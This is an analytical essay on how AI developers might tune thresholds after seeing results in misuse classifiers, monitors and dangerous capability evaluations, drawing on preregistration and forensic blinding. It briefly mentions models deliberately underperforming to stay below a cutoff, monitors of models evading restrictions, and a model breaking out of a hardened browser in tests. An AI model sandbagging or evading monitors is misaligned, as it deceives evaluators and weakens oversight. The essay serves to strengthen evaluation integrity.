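# Preventing post hoc threshold tuning in AI safety monitors and dangerous capability evaluations

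## How thresholds turn scores into safety decisions

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and look for harmful use afterwards. Both activities produce scores, and companies usually decide when to act on them by setting a threshold, a value at or above which they block a request, open an investigation or hold back a model. Post hoc threshold tuning means choosing, moving or reinterpreting a threshold based on the results it is meant to judge. A developer that sees the results before settling the rule can reach the decision it already preferred, perhaps without noticing. The four broad responses are to fix thresholds in advance, to control what evaluators see and when, to test the running system blind, and to keep thresholds open to revision while publishing the reasons for each change.

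### Scores and flag thresholds

A score is the number that a misuse classifier, monitor or dangerous capability evaluation assigns to an item or a model before anyone makes a decision. A misuse classifier is a model that scores requests or answers for harmful use. A monitor scores an AI model's actions, reasoning or internal activity for unwanted behaviour, such as trying to get around a security restriction. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example in biology or through cyberattacks.

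For classifiers and monitors, the rule is a flag threshold, the score at or above which the system flags an item. Our running example is a hypothetical cyber misuse classifier, with invented figures, that gives each request a score between 0 and 1. Its developer has collected 100 requests that security specialists judged harmful and 10,000 that they judged harmless, many of the harmless ones from engineers defending their own networks. The results at three possible flag thresholds are as follows.

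| Flag threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 62 | 38 | 40 | 9,960 | 62% | 0.4% |
| 0.70 | 81 | 19 | 150 | 9,850 | 81% | 1.5% |
| 0.50 | 93 | 7 | 600 | 9,400 | 93% | 6.0% |

The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 catches 12 more harmful requests but also stops 450 more harmless ones. Every item that scores above 0.70 also scores above 0.50, so lowering the threshold can only add flags, and neither rate can fall.

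In real traffic, a smaller share of flags is correct than in the table, because harmful requests are rarer. Suppose only 100 requests in a million are harmful. At a threshold of 0.70, the classifier still flags 81 of them, but it also flags about 15,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 186 is correct. People who review those flags, or respond to the customers whose requests were flagged, have a reason to want a higher threshold.

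*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a related trade-off across different monitors. In the study, 22 language models judged 3,010 samples, half of them misbehaviour and half harmless. For most of the models, a lower miss rate (one minus the detection rate) went with more false alarms. These monitors answered yes or no, with no visible threshold to adjust. The relation is also looser than the one in the table, because one monitor can do better than another on both rates, whereas moving a single monitor's threshold cannot improve both.

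Choosing a flag threshold by looking at data is normal and necessary. The data used for the choice are called the calibration set. A holdout set is data kept out of all choices and used only to measure the result. Suppose the cyber classifier's developer has promised a detection rate of at least 80% and a false positive rate of at most 2%. The developer picks 0.70 from the table, which is its calibration set, then runs the classifier on a holdout set and gets 77% and 1.6%, so the classifier fails on detection. Someone then tries 0.65 on the same holdout set, gets 82% and 1.9%, and reports a pass. The second threshold may well be better, but the holdout set has become another calibration set, so the developer no longer has a clean measurement. The size of the resulting error depends on the amount of data and the number of thresholds tried.

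### From capability threshold to safeguard standard

A dangerous capability evaluation leads to a decision about a whole model, but the process takes more steps. It starts with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports such thresholds in nine of the twelve developers' policies it compares. Most are defined in words rather than numbers. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

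Evaluators cannot directly test whether a model would help novices build a weapon, since that would mean letting novices try. They use proxy tasks instead, such as questions on how to rescue a failing laboratory procedure. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain that this substitution assumes a model that fails the proxy is also unable to do the dangerous thing. That assumption is false if there is another path to the harm that the test designers did not think of.

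A model's score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training used to bring out its full ability in a test. A model that refuses to answer, or is given no chance to reason first, will score below its true ability. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what people might later get the model to do.

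The evaluation cutoff is the test score taken to show that a model is above or below the capability threshold. OpenAI calls its cutoffs "indicative thresholds" and says it sets them beforehand. Evaluators write up the results in a report, and an internal committee may ask for deeper study by human experts. The finding reflects what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", not the cutoffs alone. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them cannot establish that it has.

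Anthropic specifies less in advance. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. That is candid and may be the right reading of the science, but it means Anthropic will set part of the rule when results are already arriving.

If a model is found to be above a capability threshold, the last step is to apply the safeguard standard, the condition its safeguards must meet before it may be used or released. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For each safeguard, it chooses how to measure effectiveness and what level is required. A misuse classifier is one such safeguard, so its detection rate can determine whether a dangerous model is released.

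A second running example, also invented, illustrates the route with numbers. A developer's capability threshold is "substantial help to a novice in making a known biological threat". The proxy is a test of 200 questions on laboratory troubleshooting, and specialists grade the written answers. The evaluation cutoff is 60% correct. If the model scores 60% or higher, the developer treats it as over the capability threshold and may not release it until its safeguards have withstood an attack by outside testers. Two weeks before the launch, evaluators have run the test three times. The model got 114, 122 and 130 questions right, an average of 122, or 61%.

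According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its model Astra and would slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, but it gave no numerical cutoff. It also judged the new safeguards sufficient and released Astra two days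 later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). After the capability finding, the release depended on whether the safeguards were sufficient, which is a vaguer standard than the capability threshold.

### Where a known result can influence the rule

The hypothetical biology evaluation produced a score of 61% against a cutoff of 60%. Someone who knows that score could change the verdict at any of at least seven points in the process.

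1. Choice of cutoff. A colleague points out that specialists average 72% on these questions and proposes 65% as a fairer sign of dangerous skill. The model is now below the line.
2. Choice of test items. The team drops ten questions because they may have leaked into the training data. If the model had been getting nine of them right, its average falls to 113 out of 190, or 59.5%.
3. Exclusion of runs. A software fault affected the third run, the one with 130 correct answers. Without it the average is 118, or 59%.
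4. Amount of elicitation. The evaluators can stop after one style of prompt or keep trying for another week. Reviewing its first year under its own policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate low.
5. Choice among model checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some point in training. Checkpoints differ in ability and in how often they refuse, and a developer may have several that could fairly stand for the product.
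6. Grading of borderline answers. Three answers per run that graders had accepted as just good enough become just not good enough. The average is 119, or 59.5%.
7. Reinterpretation of the wording. The 61% stands, but the committee decides that help with troubleshooting is not "substantial" help. Real wording leaves this kind of room. Anthropic had to clarify a threshold about AI doubling the rate of progress, because readers could take it to mean either faster growth in what AI systems can do or more productive researchers.

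Only the first of these changes the cutoff of 60. A developer that never moved its cutoff could still use the other six, each with a reason that would sound respectable. The effects also add up when a team drops four questions, regrades one answer and abandons a troublesome prompt, even though it may never make a change that anyone would call large.

Similar adjustments can improve the cyber classifier's results. Specialists can relabel a borderline request as harmless after the classifier misses it, or the developer can exclude a family of attacks as unrealistic after seeing a poor detection rate on it. These methods work in either direction, so a team that wanted a finding of danger could use them to raise a model's score from 59% to 60%.

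### Manipulation, bias and justified recalibration

The same edit can come about in very different ways. Suppose the biology team drops its ten questions. It is deliberate manipulation if a manager knew that a score of 61% would delay the launch and asked for a list of questions that could be cut.

In another case, nobody wants to cheat. The result is unwelcome, so the team checks it carefully and finds ten questions that might have leaked. The team would have accepted a score of 57% without this check. Every step is honest, but the errors the team finds all point in one direction because it only looked for errors in that direction. This is unconscious bias, and it may be the harder problem, since the people involved can truthfully deny having done anything wrong.

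In a third version of the case, the ten questions really had leaked, and the team would have dropped them whatever the score. Dropping them is then justified recalibration. OpenAI's replacement of a test on which Astra had scored 100% looks like another example, although the change came after the result. A perfect score may reflect memory as well as skill, and the new test left the company with the more burdensome verdict.

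The useful question about any change is whether the developer would have made it if the score had fallen on the other side of the threshold. Outsiders can rarely tell from the finished report, and even the people who made the change do not always know. The question becomes harder to answer as verdicts depend more on judgement. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

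*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements on thresholds. Respondents generally agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how companies set and evaluate thresholds, and that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a threshold, "whether intentionally or unintentionally". This is evidence of what experts expect, but it does not establish how often either problem occurs.

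### Who sets the thresholds, and what a flag costs them

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, staff build the evaluations. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders approves the threat models behind the capability thresholds, reviews the results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. These arrangements may change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version of the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work, which OpenAI disputes.

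Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a risk report when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what already exists, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The engineers who run individual classifiers and monitors presumably set the flag thresholds for them.

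For the leadership, a flag on a model means lost time and revenue. The flag on Astra delayed parts of its development and release at OpenAI by weeks. A flag from a monitor is less disruptive, but such flags are frequent. According to eWeek, OpenAI halts an internal process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needs of the work it covers. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes pause or stop customers' legitimate work, including defensive security. A product team sees complaints about such interruptions every day but may never learn of a missed attack.

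Missing a real danger also does harm, first to the public and then to the company's reputation and legal position, so a developer has its own reasons to set thresholds honestly. A safety team may even gain standing and resources from a flag. But a flag causes immediate problems for identifiable people, while the harm from a miss is uncertain and may fall on someone else. The evaluators and advisers who would have to report a flag also work for the people who would rather not hear about it. OpenAI's leadership, for example, appoints members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them, even though the group might delay a launch that leadership wants.

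## The case for fixing thresholds in advance through preregistration

Advocates of preregistration want evaluators to record their hypotheses, analysis and decision rule, with a date, before seeing the data. In the hypothetical biology evaluation, the team would have written down the 60% cutoff, the 200 questions and the grading rules before the model answered any of them. A colleague could still propose raising the cutoff to 65% after the model scored 61%, but everyone would know that the proposal came after the score.

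The case for preregistration rests mostly on preventing honest error rather than fraud. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists 34 often arbitrary choices that researchers make, from first formulating a hypothesis to writing the final report. According to *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, published in Trends in Cognitive Sciences, preregistration reduces "unnoticed flexibility", so that readers can tell planned research from unplanned. Advocates still allow researchers to report unexpected findings, as long as they label them as unplanned.

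### A filed plan and a reviewed plan

In ordinary preregistration, researchers write a plan and upload it to a registry, which dates it and keeps the original version. They then collect the data, run the planned analysis and report the result, noting any departures from the plan. Nobody has to read the plan before the study starts. Clinical trials work similarly. A 1997 US law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, where investigators name a primary outcome, the one measure on which they will judge the treatment, and any secondary outcomes.

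A registered report adds peer review to preregistration. Researchers first send a journal their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers can ask for changes, such as a larger sample or a less ambiguous rule, before any data are collected. Once satisfied, the editors promise to publish the study whatever the results, provided that the researchers follow the approved plan. The researchers then register the plan, collect the data and submit the complete paper. Reviewers check whether the researchers kept to the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They may not reject the paper because the result disappoints them or because they have changed their minds about the method.

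If a plan is filed in advance, anyone can compare it with the report and spot a changed rule. Review before data collection also closes gaps in the plan, and a promise to publish regardless of the outcome removes much of the authors' reason to prefer one result.

### Heart trials before and after registration

The best-known numbers from medicine come from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They recalculated the primary outcome results of 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. The later teams had all registered their trials before publication, and none of the earlier teams had.

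Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the teams had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the 25 could have reported a success, which is not far from the earlier 57%.

Registration and date coincide perfectly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin set aside some other explanations because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%) and trials this large rarely go unpublished. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for new treatments to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow a causal conclusion.

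Their list of trials suggests that harder targets may also explain some of the drop in successes. Ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which a drug can change more easily than it can prevent a death. Among the later trials, 21 of 25 counted deaths, heart attacks or other clinical events. The figure of 12 in 25 deserves more weight than the headline comparison because it compares outcomes within the same trials. It probably overstates how freely researchers could have chosen a different main result, though, because some of those 12 measures would have looked odd in that role.

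Registration also does little if nobody compares the plan with the paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether the outcomes specified before each trial began appeared in the published report, for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Although they counted openly declared changes as correct, they found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The trial teams had reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary outcomes correctly, and had added 365 new outcomes without disclosing that they were new. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare such changes.

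Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected every letter they received. Editors at the New England Journal replied that they use their own judgement about which outcomes to report, and editors at Annals of Internal Medicine suggested that switching is acceptable if it leaves the main results unaffected. The editors have a point, because an extra secondary outcome need not mislead anyone. The COMPare team deliberately did not judge whether a change did harm, so the 87% measures failure to disclose, not bias. In earlier research the team summarises, a typical study found a discrepancy on the primary outcome in 31% of trials. Where researchers checked the direction, the switches favoured significant results in half the trials.

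Each comparison took between one and seven hours, which is little work compared with running a dangerous capability evaluation. But an AI registry would need to assign someone to make the comparisons and give them the power to publish what they find.

### Registered reports, vague plans and silent deviations

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology, whose plans had been peer reviewed, with a random sample of 152 standard papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard papers.

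That gap is very large, but researchers chose which format to use. They may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, since the journal will publish the study even if it fails, and the format may attract unusually careful people. The gap also combines two kinds of bias. Journals tend to leave negative studies unpublished, and authors adjust their analyses until the results look positive. Only the second resembles post hoc threshold tuning. Scheel and colleagues suggest that a reduction in either or both plausibly contributes to the gap, so the 52 points do not show how much tuning a reviewed plan prevents.

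The evidence is weaker for plans that researchers merely file. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur and Cook examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until its result passes the conventional line for statistical significance. They found no meaningful difference between registered and unregistered studies, but significantly less p-hacking in registered studies that had a complete analysis plan. In the published version, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues explain that many registrations lack an analysis plan or enough detail to constrain the researchers.

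Structured templates help make preregistrations more specific. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker et al., 2020) compared 53 plans written on a nearly blank form with 53 written on a structured form and checked for completeness by an independent reader. The structured plans left less room for later choices, though neither form eliminated it. The difference was a Cliff's delta of 0.49, which means that for a randomly chosen pair with one plan of each kind, the chance that the structured plan is more restrictive exceeds the chance that it is less restrictive by 49 percentage points.

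Researchers also depart from their plans without telling readers. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Two followed the plan exactly. The authors disclosed every deviation in one other study and none in nine. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* reports a similar problem in a small, later sample, where only four papers (28%) either kept to the plan or disclosed every change. Deviating is often right, for instance when an assumption behind the analysis turns out to be false, but a badge leads readers to assume that nothing changed.

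Advocates of preregistration have always asked for specific plans and honest reporting of changes, so none of this refutes them. But an AI developer could announce that it preregisters its evaluations and still have very little protection against post hoc threshold tuning.

### The objection from weak theory

Some critics think that even a detailed, faithfully followed plan does not address the main problem. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Szollosi and colleagues argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory it represents, and that writing the test down in advance does not strengthen a weak link. They also see little reason to expect preregistration to prompt researchers to develop better theories. *The value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, approvingly quotes a critic named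 Francis, who asks what one would learn from registered predictions that came from coin flips. The post also describes a preregistered study on inequality and support for redistribution. Its result was the opposite of the prediction, in a way consistent with noise, but the study was still presented as experimental evidence of an effect.

Defenders of preregistration have responded to its critics. In lecture slides, Lakens (2025) quotes the view that most criticism of preregistration is "half-baked" and raises issues that others have already dealt with. *Even those with strong theories should preregister their studies* (SIPS, 2025), a psychology conference talk, grants that a strong theory may gain nothing in principle from registration, because its predictions are already clear. But it argues that few people have the skill and time to recognize a strong theory in practice, and that registration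 can help such theories get the recognition they now lack.

The two sides are mostly discussing different failures. Preregistration stops people from fitting the rule to the result, but it cannot make the rule a good one. A bad rule is a serious problem for AI evaluations. The hypothetical biology test assumes that models begin to give novices substantial help when they score 60% on troubleshooting questions, which nobody has shown.

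Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to justify such numbers more rigorously. For each route to harm, they multiplied the number of attacks in a year by the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm from each success, then estimated how much AI adds to the total. They produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks but concluded that the evidence for biology was too thin to support any numerical floor. They also described the developers' existing thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification.

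A preregistered cutoff of 60% would therefore still be a guess. Preregistration is useful because the team cannot quietly replace the guess with a more convenient one, and outsiders can challenge it before a launch depends on it. But preregistration gives no reason to choose 60% over 50%, and a developer that registered a lax cutoff would look more rigorous than it was.

### Proposals for AI evaluations

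In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviews evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and complains that the companies usually do not explain which results would change their minds. This leaves readers without even a rough threshold to dispute. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI placed it below the High threshold without explaining how it had weighed those scores.

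McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard that would fill this gap. It has 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests, and 23 outside experts commented on drafts. Under one criterion, a developer should give the range of scores on each important test that would indicate a dangerous ability, or its absence, and explain why it chose that range. It should also disclose whether it set the range before or after running the test. Under another criterion, the developer should describe the evidence that would have overturned its overall conclusion, and disclose whether it registered this in advance, either in public or with a credible third party.

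McCaslin and colleagues give sample answers with invented figures. In one, a developer registers that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability, because human novices score 60%. A higher score would be only minor evidence of danger and would lead to more testing. In another, the developer sends the British and American AI institutes five conditions before testing begins, such as a gain of at least 30 percentage points for novices who use the model. If the model meets three of the five, it moves to a higher risk tier. The developer may change its interpretation later but must acknowledge the change.

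STREAM stresses that it is a standard for disclosure, not evaluation quality. A developer earns full marks on these points by admitting that it chose its ranges after seeing the scores and registered nothing. Some developers would presumably register a plan to avoid publishing that admission, which may be the standard's main effect on post hoc tuning.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses human uplift trials, which measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. Participants attempt a safe stand-in for a dangerous task, some with ordinary tools such as web search and some with the model's help. The model also attempts the task alone. The main result is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes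 infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible.

They propose that national AI safety institutes host a "secure preregistration track". Researchers would deposit their plan in a repository with restricted access, and independent experts would review the method before data collection, as in a registered report. Vetted auditors could read the plan, but the public would not see sensitive protocols early.

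The statistical requirements differ from those in most research, which guard against claiming an effect too easily because scientists hope to find one. A developer usually hopes to find no effect, and a small, noisy trial will usually find none even when the effect is real. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also ask for an equivalence test, in which researchers fix the largest harmless effect in advance and must show statistically that the true effect is smaller, because they don't accept "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They warn that strict corrections for testing many outcomes at once can hide a real danger, and would have researchers report the results with and without those corrections.

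Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine public evaluations and found that four didn't state a sample size and some of the others had only eight or ten people per group, which is too few. Anthropic measured a ratio of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, which was statistically significant, and 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, which was not. Without knowing how many people took part, a reader can't tell whether the Sonnet 4 result wasn't significant because the model is harmless or because the trial was small.

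The size of a trial depends heavily on the smallest effect its designers want to detect. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task unaided. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 28 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold rise, to 50%, and about 325 per group for the same chance of detecting a doubling, to 20%. Vaccaro and colleagues mention a fivefold effect as an example of a safety concern. A developer that adopted that threshold could meet the power requirement with a fairly small trial and still have a poor chance of detecting that its model doubled the number of successful novices. The smallest effect of concern is therefore another threshold that developers should set in advance and justify.

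In a registered report, the journal commits to publishing a study whatever it finds, so researchers have less to gain from a particular result. None of these proposals can offer developers a similar guarantee of release, because the evaluation exists to make release conditional. A secure track would remove much of the opportunity to tune thresholds but leave the motive as strong as before. The striking figures from psychology come from registered reports, which reduce both. The economics results, which showed a benefit only with complete plans, are a better guide to what an AI developer could expect.

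### What a plan for the biology evaluation would contain

A complete plan must address every point where a known score could influence the verdict. A plan for the hypothetical biology evaluation might look like this.

| Part of the plan | What the team fixes before testing |
|---|---|
| Model | The checkpoint that the developer intends to release, in a version that does not refuse |
| Items | The same 200 questions, in a sealed file; 40 separate questions for practice |
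| Elicitation budget | Ten working days of prompt design on the practice questions, a list of permitted tools, then one answer per question in each of three runs |
| Grading | Two specialists using a written guide; a third settles disagreements; "just good enough" counts as correct |
| Exclusions | Drop a question only if a search finds it in the training data before the first run; drop a run only if the logs show a fault, and then repeat it |
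| Cutoff | An average of 60% correct |
| Uncertainty | The model counts as below the cutoff only if the upper 95% confidence bound is under 60% |
| Action | If the model is not below the cutoff, no release until its safeguards have withstood an attack by outside testers |

A preregistered cutoff means little unless the elicitation budget is fixed too. Stein-Perlman describes a test of AI research ability on which Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15. When the company recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts, it rose to about 0.72. If the cutoff had been 0.5, the same model would have been below it on the first score and above it on the second. The preregistration has to set a minimum budget as well as a maximum, or evaluators could stop as soon as they got a score they liked.

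The rule for uncertainty can change the verdict more than most arguments about the cutoff. The 200 questions are a sample of those the specialists could have written, so the score has a margin of error of about six points, using a one-sided bound. The model would count as safely below 60% only if it averaged 108 correct answers or fewer, which is 54%. With 800 questions, it could score about 57% and still count as safely below. Without a rule for uncertainty in the plan, the team could see a score of 57% and then decide whether to mention the margin of error.

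Under this plan, the model that scored 61% does not pass, and regrading three borderline answers to lower its score to 59.5% would not change that. However, evaluators would face the same temptation with a model that scored 55%. A margin changes the score at which small edits matter, but only the rules on items, grading and exclusions restrict the edits themselves.

The last row of the table sets out what the committee has already agreed must follow from the score, so its members can no longer reinterpret the word "substantial". They may still have good reasons to overrule the plan, such as an unforeseen flaw in the test, so the plan also needs a procedure for amendments.

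Preregistration is easier for the cyber misuse classifier. Its developer can register the flag threshold and the promised detection and false positive rates, then test the classifier on the holdout set once. If the classifier fails, the developer may move the threshold but must collect a fresh holdout set before claiming a pass. This is feasible because new requests arrive every day, although harmful ones are rare and specialists have to label them.

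### Scores that developers already know

Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. A clinical trial has no results until patients enrol, but an AI developer tests checkpoints throughout training, so it has a good idea of how the finished model will score before evaluating it. If successive checkpoints scored 48%, 54% and 58% on the biology questions, the developer could register a cutoff of 65% the day before the final run, knowing that the model would probably score below it, and still truthfully claim that it set the cutoff in advance.

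The plan has to predate the first run of the test on any checkpoint of the model, and ideally the start of training. Sealed questions help too, because the team cannot adjust its items or grading guide to answers it has never seen. They are only a partial solution, since scores on the practice questions still show roughly how the model will score on the sealed ones. Evaluators also need to see some results to elicit capabilities well. In one of STREAM's example answers, the team improves its prompts by reading transcripts from a subset of the test and fixing whatever made the model fail for spurious reasons. A separate practice set at least keeps this work away from the questions used for the final score.

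Even a developer who writes the plan before training a model already has results from older models. If the previous model scored 52% and each generation has gained about eight points, the developer can predict 60% for the next one and choose a threshold with that in mind. Good safety practice makes such predictions more accurate. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to forecast when their models will reach a risk threshold, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating a new model's uplift from its scores on cheaper tests.

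A partial remedy is to tie the cutoff to something other than AI models' scores, such as the average score of human specialists or the judgement of an outside panel that has not seen any model's results. McCaslin and colleagues favour human comparisons and warn that comparing each model with the last can make every model look acceptable while the absolute level of danger climbs. Human comparisons also leave room to adjust the cutoff. In one of their hypothetical examples, 15 experts average 62%, with a confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A developer that promised to use "the expert average" as its cutoff could defend almost any number in that range, and it could shift the average by changing who counts as an expert or how long they get. The developer therefore has to run the human study first and register the resulting number.

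### Plans that are dangerous to publish

A medical registry can publish the full plan of a drug trial without much risk, but an attacker could learn from a detailed plan for a biological weapons evaluation which steps are hard and which prompts defeat the safeguards. Publication can also spoil the test, because the questions may end up in the next model's training data. Even a description of the test and its cutoff might do damage, because models can deliberately underperform in evaluations, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, and a model with access to the plan could aim to score below the cutoff.

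A developer could still safely publish much of a plan, including the number of questions, the elicitation budget, the exclusion rules, the cutoff, the margin of error and the action that follows, while withholding the questions, the marking guide and the jailbreaks. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the hazardous details to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, which would supply a statement for the developer's report. The developer can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file containing these details, so that others can later confirm that it has not changed.

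The evidence from medicine is least encouraging about confidential preregistration. The COMPare team found undisclosed changes because anyone could compare the registry with the journal article. The journals responsible for checking had missed the changes or accepted them. With a secure track, only the institute and the auditors it admits could make this comparison. They would need enough staff to check every evaluation, and permission to publish discrepancies that the developer would prefer to explain in private.

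## The case for controlling what evaluators see and when

The plan for the hypothetical biology evaluation states that barely adequate answers count as correct. Two specialists still have to decide which answers are adequate, and they may judge the doubtful ones differently if they know that the model is averaging 61% and will launch in two weeks. Nobody can write down every such judgement in advance. Sequential unmasking, a procedure from forensic science, addresses this problem by revealing information to the examiner in a fixed order and recording the examiner's judgement at each stage, before the examiner learns anything that could sway it.

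### Reading a DNA sample towards a suspect

A DNA profile lists the variants, or alleles, that a person carries at certain places in the genome, normally two at each place. Laboratory instruments show them as peaks on a chart. A crime scene sample may mix DNA from several people, or contain so little that some alleles produce a faint peak or none at all. The examiner then has to judge whether a small peak is an allele or noise, and whether the test missed any alleles.

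Suppose the chart shows strong peaks for alleles 12 and 14 and a faint one for 17. An examiner who knows the suspect's alleles could match this chart to three different suspects. The faint peak looks real if the suspect carries 14 and 17, but it looks like noise if the suspect carries 12 and 14. If the suspect carries 14 and 19, the examiner can suppose that the test missed the 19.

The examiner also reports how rare a match is, and explaining away mismatches makes that number wrong too. In an invented example, a profile covers ten independent places, and one unrelated person in five would match at each. About one person in 10 million would match at all ten. But if the examiner would have explained away up to three mismatches, wherever they fell, about one person in 1,200 would have been declared a match, while the examiner would still have told the court one in 10 million.

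*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposes dividing the work between a case manager, who knows about the investigation, and an analyst, who at first knows only the sample.

1. The analyst reads the crime sample alone, lists its alleles, estimates how many people contributed and how likely it is that the test missed something, and writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person.
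2. The case manager reveals the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim in a sexual assault. The analyst works out what remains and updates the written list.
3. Still without the suspect's profile, the laboratory calculates how common people who fit the list are.
4. The analyst sees the suspect's profile and checks it against the list.

The list in the first step is a decision rule that the analyst fixes before knowing the result, so the procedure amounts to a small preregistration for every case. Unlike an ordinary plan, it doesn't require anyone to foresee the ambiguities. The analyst decides how to interpret a faint peak when it appears, and only later learns whom the decision hurts. Krane and colleagues did not want analysts to work in complete ignorance. For example, the material a stain was found on can determine how to extract the DNA, and they left such choices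 to the case manager.

### Limits on second thoughts

Under the 2008 proposal, analysts could revise their first reading after seeing the suspect's profile, as long as they documented the change. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) argued in *Context Management Toolbox* that this was too permissive, because documenting a biased change only makes the bias easier to see. But they did not want to forbid changes, since a reference sample sometimes alerts an examiner to a real oversight. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, offers several compromises, such as capping the number of changes or letting examiners add to the first analysis but delete nothing from it.

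Dror and colleagues' most useful idea is to have examiners record how confident they are in each part of the first analysis. An examiner who marked a feature as doubtful can later revise it without much explanation. If the examiner marked it as certain, a revision would trigger a blind review by a colleague, or the laboratory could prohibit it. This works because the examiner states which judgements are open to change before having a reason to change any of them. Dror and colleagues also cite an FBI study of fingerprint examiners, in which an examiner who made an erroneous identification had substantially revised the analysis after seeing the reference print.

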